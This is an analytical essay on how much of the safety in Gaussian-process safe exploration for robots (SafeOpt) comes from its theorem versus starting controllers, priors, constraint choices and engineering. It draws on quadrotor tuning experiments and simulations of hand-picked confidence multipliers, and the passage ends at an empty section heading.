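# How much of the safety in robot experiments with Gaussian-process exploration comes from the theory, and how much from starting controllers, priors and engineering

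## What does a Gaussian-process safety guarantee promise, and what must people supply first?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error when some trials could do damage. In robotics, the clearest example is controller tuning. A controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and most controllers contain a few numbers, called gains, that an engineer has to set. Suppose a small drone must fly one metre sideways and stop. One gain sets how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from the target, and another sets how strongly it damps its own speed. The drone reaches the target late if the gains are too low, but if they are too high it amplifies sensor noise, starts to oscillate and may crash. An engineer could calculate good gains from an exact model of the drone, but time delays and a manufacturer's closed on-board software can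 make such a model impossible to get. So the engineer tries gains on the drone itself and scores each flight.

Bayesian optimisation automates that search. A statistical model fitted to the flights so far predicts the score of every untried pair of gains, and an algorithm uses the predictions to pick the next pair. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used the method on physical hardware. The method is attractive because tens of experiments may be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

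Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can test gains that crash the drone. Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every setting it tests, not only the final one, to respect the safety limits. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt, and tried it on film recommendation and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to robots that have several safety limits separate from the performance score. Both papers prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting. The theorem's assumptions determine how much credit it deserves when a robot gets through its experiments undamaged.

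### Predicting an untried setting

Here *a* is one setting of the gains and g(a) is the safety quantity, defined so that the setting is safe if g(a) ≥ 0. For the drone, g(a) could be the fastest rotation allowed minus the fastest rotation during the flight. Nobody knows g beforehand, and each flight gives one noisy measurement of g(a).

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried setting. Its predictions depend on a kernel, k(a, a′), which sets how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. In the usual kernels, this correlation fades with distance, over a range set by a parameter called the length-scale. The kernel, its parameters, the noise level and any physics model make up the prior, which is the set of assumptions built into the model before the first experiment.

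After some flights, the prediction μ(a) and its standard deviation s(a) follow from two formulas:

μ(a) = **k**(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **y**

s²(a) = k(a, a) − **k**(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**(a)

Here **y** is the vector of measurements, **k**(a) is the vector of kernel values between *a* and the settings already flown, K is the matrix of kernel values among those settings, I is the identity matrix and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. After a single flight at a₀, the formulas reduce to μ(a) = k(a, a₀)·y / (k(a₀, a₀) + σ²) and s²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a, a₀)² / (k(a₀, a₀) + σ²).

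In an invented example, g is measured in units of the noise, so σ = 1, its prior standard deviation is 10, and the first flight gives y = 15, well on the safe side. At a nearby pair of gains, whose correlation with the first is 0.9, the model predicts 13.4 with a standard deviation of 4.45. At a more distant pair, with correlation 0.5, it predicts 7.4 with a standard deviation of 8.7. The confidence interval is μ(a) ± β·s(a), where the confidence multiplier β is the number of standard deviations on each side. With β = 2, the lower end of the interval is about 4.5 at the nearby pair, above the limit, and about −10 at the distant one. The first flight is therefore enough to certify the nearby pair, which nobody has flown, but not the distant one.

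The engineer's choices largely determine how far the certificate reaches. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Matérn kernel, a standard choice for moderately smooth functions. With this kernel, settings about 0.3 length-scales apart have a correlation of 0.9, and settings about one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.5. If the engineer had entered a length-scale three times as long, the same flight would have certified the farther setting too, even though nobody had learned anything more about the drone.

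### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt starts from a safe seed, which is one or more settings assumed safe before exploration begins. In each round, it first computes a lower bound l(a) and an upper bound u(a) on every measured quantity for each candidate setting a.

The algorithm uses the lower bounds to form the safe set, the settings it currently certifies and may try. Sui and colleagues do this with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes. If the lower bound at some certified setting is 10, and g can fall by at most 20 per unit of gain, then every setting within half a unit is also safe. In symbols, a′ joins the safe set if some setting a already in it satisfies l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removed the constant from the algorithm, so that a setting counts as safe when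 its own lower bound is at or above the limit. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe that variant as particularly popular in robotics. If there are several constraints, a setting must satisfy all of them.

Testing the whole safe set would waste flights, so the algorithm considers only two kinds of setting. Potential expanders are safe settings where a measurement as high as the upper bound would let the algorithm classify at least one new setting as safe. Potential maximisers are safe settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set, so they could still be the best. The algorithm picks whichever of these settings has the widest confidence interval. The drone flies with those gains, and the algorithm adds the new measurements of performance and safety to the GP before choosing again.

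Early rounds mostly probe the edge of the safe set, because uncertainty is usually greatest there. Later rounds alternate between expanding the set and refining the best gains found so far. Whenever the engineer stops, the search returns the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance. This may not be the best setting overall, because the safe set grows outwards from the seed and the search will not reach better gains that lie beyond a band of unsafe ones. The theory therefore measures success against the best setting safely reachable from the seed.

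### The theorem

The safety result of Berkenkamp and colleagues is this:

Pr( gᵢ(aₙ) ≥ 0 for every constraint i and every experiment n ) ≥ 1 − δ

provided that the multiplier in the confidence intervals is

β = B + 4σ √( γ + 1 + ln(1/δ) ).

(They write the multiplier as β^½, so their β is the square of this one.) The setting tested in experiment n is aₙ, and δ is the probability of failure that the engineer will accept. The noise bound σ means that measurement errors must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The information capacity γ is the most that the measurements made so far could have revealed about the unknown functions, whichever settings had been tested. It grows with the number of measurements, though less than proportionally for many common kernels, so β rises slowly during a run.

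B is an assumed upper limit on how large and irregular the unknown function is, relative to the kernel. The measure used is the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at various settings, h(a) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(a, aⱼ), and the limits of such sums. For a finite sum, the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ). Functions that take large values have a large norm. So do functions that vary over distances shorter than the kernel's length-scale, because building them takes large coefficients of opposite sign.

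With this β, the intervals contain the true functions at every setting and in every experiment simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, any setting whose lower bound meets the safety limit is safe. The algorithm tests only such settings and the seed, which is assumed to be safe. The theorem also shows that after a finite number of experiments, the algorithm's answer is within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable setting.

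With the drone's invented numbers, B = 2, δ = 0.01 and g as the only quantity measured, the formula gives γ = 2.3 and a β of about 13 after one flight. Raising β from 2 to 13 reduces the distance from the seed within which the first flight certifies settings from nearly half a length-scale to about 0.03 length-scales. This is partly due to the constant 4 in the formula. Fiedler and colleagues restate the underlying result with √2 in its place, which lowers β to 6 and extends the certified distance to 0.14 length-scales. The formula in the original paper by Sui and colleagues gives a multiplier in the hundreds. Fiedler and colleagues point out that bounds this wide can stop exploration altogether. In most practical applications, people instead set β to a constant such as 2 or 3.

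The theorem bounds the probability of any safety violation during a whole run. With δ = 0.01, if one could repeat the entire sequence of experiments with fresh noise, at most one repetition in a hundred would contain a violation. This is much stronger than a 1 per cent risk in each experiment, which would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one violation over 30 independent experiments.

It is also a conditional promise, and δ does not measure the doubt about the conditions. Chance enters through the data only, as Fiedler and colleagues stress; the unknown function is fixed. In one respect this makes the theorem very strong. An adversary could pick the function, knowing exactly how SafeOpt works, and the guarantee would still hold as long as the norm stayed below B. But no part of δ is set aside for the possibility that B is too small, that the kernel is wrong or that the seed was unsafe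 to begin with. An engineer who is 80 per cent sure of her assumptions and sets δ = 0.01 can claim, on the strength of the theorem, about 79 per cent assurance and not 99. (The run may well be safer than that. The theorem just gives no grounds for saying so.)

### What people have to supply

People must first supply a safe seed, a setting already known to be safe, because without one the algorithm has no first experiment it is allowed to run. The theorem assumes this setting is available and does not help find it. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that in robotics, a simulation or domain knowledge can often provide a setting that is safe but performs poorly.

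People must also choose a kernel whose RKHS contains the true function. Sui and colleagues note that on a finite list of candidate settings, this requirement is met automatically by any universal kernel, meaning one flexible enough to approximate every continuous function. On a continuous range of gains, the length-scale matters, because a function can belong to the RKHS of a kernel with one length-scale but not to that of the same kernel with another. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the kernel's parameters before the experiments begin rather than letting the algorithm learn them as it goes, because confidence intervals re-estimated from data the algorithm selected may not contain the true function.

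The norm bound B looks like the hardest item on the list to supply. The formula needs a number, so knowing that the norm is finite is not enough. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical characterisations of the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a concrete upper bound, except in trivial cases. An engineer can say how fast a drone may safely rotate, but it is hard to see how she would find out whether B is 2 or 20. Choosing a high value to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because if B is too large the algorithm cannot explore beyond its seed.

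The noise bound is easier to interpret. For the drone, it has to cover sensor error, small differences in starting position and random disturbances. Repeated flights with the same gains give some idea of how large it should be, but a camera that occasionally returns a wildly wrong position could still violate the bound.

Only some versions need a Lipschitz constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that safety holds without one, but it then becomes difficult to prove that the search eventually covers everything it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues keep the Lipschitz constant L and remove the kernel and norm bound from the safety guarantee. Their variant certifies a′ from a measurement y at *a* whenever y − E − L·d(a, a′) ≥ 0, where E is a hard limit on the noise, d is the distance between the settings and zero is again the safety limit. This guarantee is certain rather than probable,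 but it fails if the function is steeper than L. People may find L easier to judge than the kernel and norm bound it replaces.

Last, each experiment must measure the constraint. The theorem covers only g, so a drone that keeps its rotation within the limit can still fly into a wall. The function g must also stay the same throughout the run. If the drone behaves differently on a low battery, an engineer can add the battery level as an input to the model, but the extended theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues then requires a setting known to be safe at every battery level that comes up.

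### Premises and safeguards

All of these are premises of the theorem. Robot laboratories also have protections that are not in the formula above, such as an emergency stop, a backup controller that takes over when the one under test approaches a limit, and people watching. Stenger and colleagues describe tuning problems in which operators or automatic safety functions abort an experiment when they detect dangerous behaviour.

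A premise is something the theorem needs in order to apply, such as a safe seed. Removing a safeguard, such as an emergency stop, leaves the theorem and its δ unchanged and affects only how much harm a violation does. Some items are harder to classify. The limit at which g reaches zero is an input to the algorithm, but the constraint margin, which is the distance between that limit and actual damage, is a safeguard. A backup controller is usually a safeguard too, but some algorithms build one into their safety mechanism, and the assumption that it works is then a premise.

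The theorem applies only if the drone's starting gains are safe, and those gains alone don't show which others are safe to try, so it makes little sense to credit the drone's safety to just the theorem or just the starting gains. One can still ask whether the theorem's premises held for that drone, how anybody knew, and whether the certificates kept it from flying gains that a less careful search would have tried. An emergency stop, however, does compete with the theorem as an explanation, since a run can end without damage simply because somebody pressed the button.

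## What kept the early quadrotor experiments safe?

The experiments that brought SafeOpt into robotics can help distinguish premises from safeguards because the researchers reported a serious crash as well as the successes. Felix Berkenkamp, Andreas Krause and Angela Schoellig tuned the gains of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* reported the first task, and the 2016 preprint by Berkenkamp and colleagues repeated it and added three more. Stenger and colleagues credit this work with introducing safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics.

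### The drone before any learning

SafeOpt tuned only two numbers in the drone's control system, and the rest of that system helped keep the drone in the air. Both numbers were in an outer loop that computed a tilt command from the drone's horizontal position and speed. Fixed control laws handled altitude and heading, and Parrot's proprietary on-board controller converted commands for tilt, climb rate and turn rate into motor commands. Overhead motion-capture cameras measured position and orientation accurately, so most of the noise in the scores came from small differences in where each flight started.

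A bad pair of gains could still make the drone oscillate or fly off, but SafeOpt did not change the altitude and heading loops. The authors report no search without these loops or without the on-board controller, so it is unknown how much these layers contributed to safety.

The role of people is harder to establish. Each round of computation took less than a second on an ordinary laptop, and Berkenkamp and colleagues say the experiments could run "without interruptions or human interventions". This presumably describes a normal run, and somebody could still have been standing by. In describing the set-up, they don't mention an emergency stop, net, tether or backup controller, or say which gains the drone used to fly back to its starting point between tests.

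### Thirty flights with a linear controller

In the first task, the drone had to move one metre sideways and settle within five seconds. The control law was

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ

where u is the tilt command, x the position, r the target and ẋ the speed. The authors let each gain range from −0.6 to 0.1 and started from (−0.4, −0.4), a pair that was stable but performed poorly. With this sign convention the useful gains are negative. Positive gains certainly lead to crashes, according to the authors, and lowering the gains further from the seed also makes the controller unstable. So there were dangerous gains in both directions.

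The score penalised position error, speed, pitch angle, angular velocity and the size of the commands, added up over 350 samples. It was also the only measure of safety, and a pair of gains counted as safe if it did not score significantly worse than the seed. The safety limit had to be somewhat below the seed's score, because a limit exactly at that score would have prevented the algorithm from certifying any neighbouring gains.

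The researchers set the length-scale to 0.05 for both gains because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 to make performance very different. This made the search area 14 length-scales wide in each direction. They set the prior standard deviation to 5 per cent of the initial performance and the noise to 10 per cent. They chose a confidence multiplier of 2 by hand, and *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) also uses a hand-picked 2. Since the prior mean equalled the safety limit, SafeOpt treated any pair of gains far from the data as unsafe.

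The first three of the 30 experiments tested gains close to the seed, later ones were spaced more widely across the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. The tuned controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target. The authors report that no tested gains fell below the safety limit.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* points out that a standard Bayesian optimiser would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, and that these gains make the drone unstable. The authors did not report flying that comparison. The comparison also favours SafeOpt somewhat, because they included positive gains on purpose and say that in practice one would exclude settings known to be unsafe. Just over a quarter of the search area has at least one positive gain. If all of those pairs crash the drone, 30 random picks would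 have had about one chance in 10,000 of avoiding them all, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. But an engineer who ruled out positive gains beforehand would have avoided them too.

The unstable gains on the other side of the seed are a better test, because the authors had not excluded them and the search began near them. SafeOpt apparently avoided them, but the authors did not map where instability begins, so it is unclear from the results how close the search came. They also don't say whether they judged violations by each flight's noisy score or by the model's estimate.

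It is also unclear from the published numbers how cautious the kernel was in this run. The first paper defines the 5 and 10 per cent figures relative to the initial controller's total cost. The later preprint defines them relative to that controller's performance measured from a reference value near the safety limit, a quantity only a twentieth as large as the total cost. On the first definition, SafeOpt would need about 20 flights with the initial controller before its lower bound on that controller's performance reached the limit, yet in this run three flights were enough to locate the initial safe region. On the second, one flight would certify gains up to about 0.05 away, but the initial controller's score would lie 20 prior standard deviations from the prior mean, so the prior would hardly be cautious. The printed formula for the limit also has a sign that would make the initial controller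 unsafe, so there is probably an error somewhere.

### A crash with certified gains

For the second task, the authors kept the one-metre step but switched to a nonlinear controller, which uses the drone's equations of motion to turn a desired acceleration into tilt commands. The desired acceleration is

(r − x)/τ² + 2ζ(ṙ − ẋ)/τ

where ṙ is the target's speed, τ is a time constant and ζ is a damping ratio. A smaller τ makes the drone chase its target more aggressively. The search started from τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8.

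Berkenkamp and colleagues expected performance to vary less smoothly with these parameters than it had with the linear gains, so they chose a more cautious prior. They kept the length-scales at 0.05 and set the noise to 5 per cent of the initial controller's tracking error. They set the prior standard deviation to 20 per cent of that error because they assumed tuning could improve the controller by roughly that much. They say these preset values "turned out to be conservative for the real system".

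The score was now the root-mean-square distance between the drone and its target. In one version of the experiment, the only safety constraint was a limit on this score. SafeOpt's safe set grew to include time constants as low as 0.3, and the algorithm eventually tested parameters that crashed the drone. The researchers stopped the experiment after this first serious crash.

In their view, the constraint measured the wrong thing. Reducing τ from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the controller respond nine times as strongly to a position error and three times as strongly to a speed error. It amplifies measurement noise in the same way, and the drone's average distance from the target can remain small while it oscillates. The linear controller's score had included angular velocity and the size of the commands, so violent oscillation would have lowered it, but the new score depended on position alone. Aggressive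 parameters scored well on it, so the search for better performance led towards violent oscillation while the "safety" value improved.

A conservative kernel could not correct this, because SafeOpt could still cover the twelve length-scales from 0.9 to 0.3 in small steps, and the quantity it checked at each step did not indicate danger.

Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), separates two sources of unsafe behaviour. In the first, people know how to measure safety but don't know the environment in advance. In the second, they have specified the objective wrongly, and the system would behave badly even with a perfect model. The thesis deals with the first. On the authors' explanation of the crash, it belongs with the second, because every tested setting could have satisfied the constraint, as the theorem guarantees, and the drone would still have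 crashed.

However, a drone that crashes early in a five-second test will probably end up far from its target and get a bad score. In the first paper, the authors had themselves argued that unstable controllers usually perform much worse over a long enough test. If the crashing flight scored below the limit, then SafeOpt had also predicted the score wrongly. Performance might have collapsed over a smaller change in parameters than the kernel allowed for, or the interval might have missed the true value by chance. The authors give no score for that flight, so it isn't clear whether the constraint was the only thing that failed. Their own diagnosis seems more natural, given how well aggressive parameters scored before the crash, but the flight's score would help to settle the question.

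### The added limit on angular velocity

The authors then added a second constraint. A quadrotor that oscillates around its target has a high angular velocity, so they required the highest angular velocity during the flight to stay at or below 0.5 radians per second, about 29 degrees per second. They modeled this constraint with a separate GP, with a length-scale of 0.2, a prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

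With this limit, exploration stopped before any violation. SafeOpt tried higher damping ratios instead of ever smaller time constants. The extra damping kept the angular velocity moderate and allowed a slightly smaller time constant, so performance still improved.

The new constraint left little room because, according to the paper, the drone can hardly make the one-metre step with an angular velocity below 0.4. A typical flight therefore came within 0.1 of the limit. With the paper's settings and a multiplier of 2, a single flight with a margin of 0.1 would not certify even the parameters just flown as safe. Certifying them would take about five identical readings. The starting parameters remain available in the meantime because the algorithm assumes they are safe. The limit thus changed the direction of the search and probably slowed it down.

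This pair of experiments is the closest thing in the preprint to a controlled comparison. The aircraft, controller, task and starting parameters were the same, and the authors describe only one prior for the performance score. The version that crashed therefore also had a working seed, short length-scales, a proprietary on-board controller and accurate position measurements. Neither these nor whatever emergency arrangements the laboratory had prevented the crash, although this doesn't show that the drone could have done without them. The evidence of having mattered is clearest for the angular velocity limit, even though the authors report only one run with it and one without.

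The limit came from the authors' knowledge of how quadrotors fail. SafeOpt can learn which gains keep the angular velocity below 0.5 radians per second, but it can't discover that angular velocity is the quantity to limit. The preprint describes the crash and then the new limit, but it doesn't say whether the crash prompted the limit or at what angular velocity the drone would have been in danger. A small violation would have been harmless if the danger began at 2 radians per second, but there was much less room for error if it began at 0.6.

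### Circles at increasing speed

In the third task, the drone followed a point moving at 1 m/s around a circle with a one-metre radius. The nonlinear controller and the priors stayed the same. The authors limited the root-mean-square tracking error to 0.2 metres and kept the angular velocity limit of 0.5 radians per second, now applied about both horizontal axes. The initial time constant was too large, so the drone lagged behind the point and flew too small a circle. SafeOpt found more aggressive parameters with which the drone tracked the point much better, and the authors report that every tested setting satisfied both constraints.

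The authors limited tracking error to ensure good tracking, and a drone that drifts 25 centimetres off a circle in free space is not necessarily in danger. They limited angular velocity to prevent unstable flight. A record with no violations of either limit is good evidence that SafeOpt respected its constraints, but only the angular velocity results concern possible damage.

The researchers then reused the data from 1 m/s to tune the controller at higher speeds. They added speed as an input to the GP, with a length-scale of 0.25 m/s, and chose the highest speed at which the model could already certify some parameters as safe. New flights at that speed let the model certify parameters at a higher one. By repeating this, they reached 1.8 m/s while staying within the constraints. A small time constant worked well at low speeds, but at high speeds the drone reached the limits of its motors and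 lagged behind the target, so it needed gentler parameters.

At 1.8 m/s, the best parameters only just satisfied the limit on tracking error, and any further increase in speed would have broken it. The authors don't say whether they learned this from a flight or from the model's predictions. They also don't report how many flights they made for the circle tasks or the nonlinear step, so readers cannot calculate a violation rate for the whole set of experiments. Even with those numbers, a handful of different tasks, apparently run once each, would be too few to confirm a failure probability of a few per cent.

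### What each ingredient contributed

In the table, "not varied" means that the authors report no run in which they removed or changed the ingredient, so its separate effect is unknown.

| Ingredient | Who supplied it | Does the theorem assume it? | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe starting parameters | The authors | Yes | Each search started from a working controller. They did not prevent the crash. Not varied. |
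| Kernel, length-scales and noise level | The authors, before the flights | Yes, and they must suit the true function | The authors call the nonlinear controller's settings conservative, but the drone crashed with them. No comparison of different priors on the same task. |
| Confidence multiplier of 2 | The authors | No; the theorem requires a calculated value | Not varied. |
| SafeOpt's rule for choosing tests | The algorithm | It is what the theorem is about | No reported violations in the linear run. The authors describe what ordinary Bayesian optimisation would do but report no flight with it. |
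| Choice of what to constrain | The authors | Yes; the theorem covers only the constraints people give it | A serious crash with the performance constraint alone, and no reported violation with the angular velocity limit added. Apparently one run of each. |
| Distance between the limits and actual damage | The authors, through the limits they chose | No | Unknown. |
| On-board controller | Parrot | No, provided its behaviour stays the same | Present in every task, including the one with the crash. Not varied. |
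| Fixed altitude and heading control | The authors | No, provided it stays the same | Left SafeOpt two parameters to tune. Not varied. |
| Motion capture | The laboratory | Only that people can measure the constraints with bounded noise | Kept measurement noise low. Not varied. |
| Emergency stop, backup controller or people standing by | Unknown | No | The authors say the experiments could run without human intervention. Nothing prevented the one reported crash. |

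## Did the robots run the algorithms that the theorems cover?

They mostly did not. The safety theorem applies to SafeOpt when the confidence multiplier β is set by a formula and changes as measurements come in. In the quadrotor experiments, Berkenkamp and his co-authors instead fixed β at 2 by hand, and many later robotics papers also used a constant. The quadrotor version of SafeOpt also left out the Lipschitz constant that the original algorithm required, but this matters less because a proof still covers the simplified version as long as β is valid.

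### The constants in the hardware papers

Fiedler and colleagues report that β was 2 in the quadrotor work, 3 in a 2019 paper on high-accuracy tracking control by Helwa and co-authors, and 3 in GoSafe, a 2021 extension of SafeOpt by Baumann and co-authors that can call on a backup controller. They list a β of 4 for GoSafe's 2023 successor, GoSafeOpt, by Sukhija and co-authors. The review by Stenger and colleagues adds a β of 2 in König and co-authors' 2021 work on a rotational drive and in a 2019 paper by Wischnewski and co-authors, and a β of 3 in a 2021 paper by Dörschel and co-authors.

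In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used some heuristic in place of the theorem's β. They inferred this for the paper that introduced SafeOpt from its descriptions, because it does not report its exact settings.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that with such constants "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost". Taken literally, this goes slightly too far. The theorem would still cover a constant that was at least as large as the calculated value throughout the run, so it is worth checking whether 2, 3 or 4 could be large enough. The tightest formula that Fiedler and colleagues discuss comes from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. If the model's noise level matches the real noise, the formula amounts to

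β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where det is the determinant of a matrix and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The determinant term starts at zero and grows with what the measurements have actually revealed about the function. It replaces the information capacity γ, which is the most they could have revealed.

With δ = 0.01, the last term contributes √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03, before the first experiment. A constant of 2 or 3 is therefore too small from the start, even with B = 0, and only a function that is zero everywhere has a norm of zero. A constant of 4 leaves less than 1 for the norm. For the invented drone with B = 2, the formula gives 5.7 after a single flight. An engineer who wanted to justify a constant of 2 with this formula would have to accept a δ of at least 13.5 per cent, and even that assumes B = 0 and no data. (She could shrink the noise part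 of the formula by entering a noise level above the real one, but this would widen the intervals by increasing s.)

A β of 2 may still be large enough, because the formula gives a value that is sufficient if its premises hold, and a smaller one may be too. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that 2 is enough. This matters for one possible explanation of the quadrotor crash, that the GP's interval had missed the true score by chance. The theorem would have limited the probability of such a miss to δ if β had been calculated from the formula and the premises had been true, but it set no useful limit with a β of 2.

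### Why researchers used constants

If the true function were a random draw from the GP prior, its value at any one setting would have a 97.7 per cent probability of lying above μ − 2s, which is two standard deviations below the predicted mean.

As Fiedler and colleagues explain, SafeOpt needs an interval that holds at every setting and in every round, whereas the 97.7 per cent applies to one setting at one time. The interval also has to hold for functions that would rarely come up in random draws. If the measurements had no noise, a function with norm B could still lie as far as B posterior standard deviations from the prediction, so a multiplier of 2 would be certain to suffice only for functions with a norm of 2 or less.

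Researchers had practical reasons to avoid the original SafeOpt formula, whose large constants can stop exploration. A 2017 result by Chowdhury and Gopalan has much smaller constants but still requires γ or an upper bound on it, which can be awkward. In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe replaced γ with a quantity computed from the data, and in their numerical experiments their intervals were rarely much wider than the usual heuristic ones.

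The difficulty of computing β is therefore a weaker excuse now than in 2015. Even then, it was perhaps weaker than people realised, because Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 thesis already contained a bound. Fiedler and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers have seldom used it.

The norm bound remains an obstacle, because all of these formulas need a number for B. Fiedler and colleagues say that, as long as safety rests on such a bound, nobody can at present ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. A researcher who abandoned the constant and calculated β from a guessed B would still be relying on a guess. The guess would at least be explicit, and β would grow with the data as the theorem requires, but the guarantee would be only as good as the number somebody had made up for B. (Some researchers try to estimate the norm from data, and others replace it with assumptions that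 engineers can judge more easily.)

### Leaving out the Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp and colleagues write that their algorithm "can be used to optimize parameters on the real robot without failures". They also say that the safety guarantee carries over to a more practical version that relaxes the assumptions of their proofs. That version drops the Lipschitz constant, which, as they say, does not affect the safety guarantee, because only the proof about finding the best reachable setting uses the constant. However, the safety proof requires a valid β, so it does not cover the hand-picked value of 2.

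The two versions may fail in different ways if β is invalid. Under the original rule, if the Lipschitz constant is right, a new setting can be unsafe only if the lower bound was already too high at the certified setting next to it. The simplified rule uses the lower bound at the new setting, so it depends on the GP's interval at a setting the robot may not have tried. A valid β makes the interval reliable there too, but setting β to 2 doesn't guarantee this.

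In the simulations described in the next part, Fiedler and colleagues tested only the original rule, with a slope limit slightly above the true maximum. That limit gave their algorithm correct information that the quadrotor version did not use. Either rule can be more permissive, depending on the function and the kernel, so the simulated failure rates could be too low or too high for the simplified version.

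### How often β = 2 fails in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues first checked whether intervals with β = 2 contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions of one variable between 0 and 1, using a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of about 0.14. This kernel is a standard choice for very smooth functions. Each function was a sum of randomly chosen basis functions of the kernel with random weights, rescaled to have a norm of exactly 10.

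For each function, they then generated 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements each, taken at random points with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. They gave the GP the correct kernel, length-scale and noise level, so that β was the only questionable setting. They counted a data set as a failure if the function left the interval at any point on a fine grid.

On average, the interval failed for 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. If this is the spread across functions, as seems likely, it is close to the largest possible for that average, 4,453, which would occur if the interval always held for some functions and always failed for the rest. So the interval probably holds nearly always for most of these functions and fails nearly always for a sizeable minority, rather than failing about 27 per cent of the time for every function. An engineer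 using β = 2 can't tell beforehand which kind of function she has.

(The preprint by Fiedler and colleagues reports the same counts but says that the functions ran from −2 to 2, with all the measurements between 0 and 1. One of the two descriptions must be wrong. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives 0 to 1 for both, which makes the test fairer, because the GP then has data across the whole range.)

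An interval can fail without a safety violation. The function might rise above the upper bound, which is harmless, or fall below the lower bound at a setting where its value is still far above the safety limit. The authors therefore ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2. They generated functions as before, set each safety limit a fifth of a standard deviation below the function's average value and started from a randomly chosen safe setting. The model again used the correct noise level. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tested at least one unsafe setting.

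The paper uses that function because it produced many violations. It was the worst of the 100 functions tested, which on average had violations in 3.95 per cent of runs. The paper defends the choice by arguing that safety has to hold for every possible function, and that a result from 10,000 runs cannot be a fluke. Both points are sound if the question is whether β = 2 carries a guarantee. But quoting 28.62 per cent as the typical failure rate of SafeOpt with β = 2 overstates it about sevenfold, even for these simulated functions.

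At least 14 of the 100 functions must have produced violations, because an average of 3.95 per cent over a million runs means about 39,500 unsafe runs, and no function contributed more than 2,862 of them.

SafeOpt's design helps explain how a single bad interval can lead to an unsafe test. The algorithm often tests near the edge of the safe set, where the lower bound is only just above the limit, so a small error can make a test unsafe. In the version the authors simulated, it also keeps the highest lower bound it has ever computed for each setting and never removes a setting from the safe set. This is harmless if all the intervals are valid, but if one is too high, any setting it wrongly certified remains available for the rest of the run, even if later measurements would put that setting's lower bound below the limit.

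### A calculated β with the wrong norm

Fiedler and colleagues then replaced the constant with the calculated β, set δ to 0.01 and varied the norm bound B. The true norm was always 10. In the table, final performance is the fraction of the distance from the safety limit to the function's maximum that the algorithm had covered by the end, averaged over all functions.

| What the authors gave SafeOpt | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average of 100 functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
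|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Calculated β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Calculated β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Calculated β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With the norm set to a quarter of its true value, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe on the function that had done worst with β = 2. The theorem's limit, had its assumptions held, would have been about 100. That limit of 1 per cent applies to each function separately, which matters because an engineer has only one function to tune. The average unsafe rate over all 100 functions was below 1 per cent, so the average alone would not reveal the failure.

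If this test used the same noise settings as the test of β = 2, the calculated multiplier stayed above 5.5 even with the norm set too low. A constant of 3 or 4 would then presumably have failed on this function too. The larger constants in some hardware papers are more cautious than 2, but theory supports them no better.

With the correct norm, the simulations produced no violations. The theorem allowed up to 1 per cent, so the calculated β was probably larger than these functions required. This caution kept nearly a third of the runs from starting, presumably because the algorithm could not certify anything beyond its starting points. With B at twice the true norm, more than two-thirds never started. These results support the researchers' practical reason for choosing constants. An engineer who doubles B to be careful may well end up with an algorithm that never explores, and one who sets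 it too low may get violations while believing that she has a guarantee.

A correct norm bound is also not enough if other assumptions are wrong. Another test used the true norm but a length-scale four times too long, and violations returned. The reported figures for this test cannot all be right, because they give violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 for the worst function, and the worst function's rate can't be below the average. The rate was apparently around 10 per cent.

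### From simulated functions to robots

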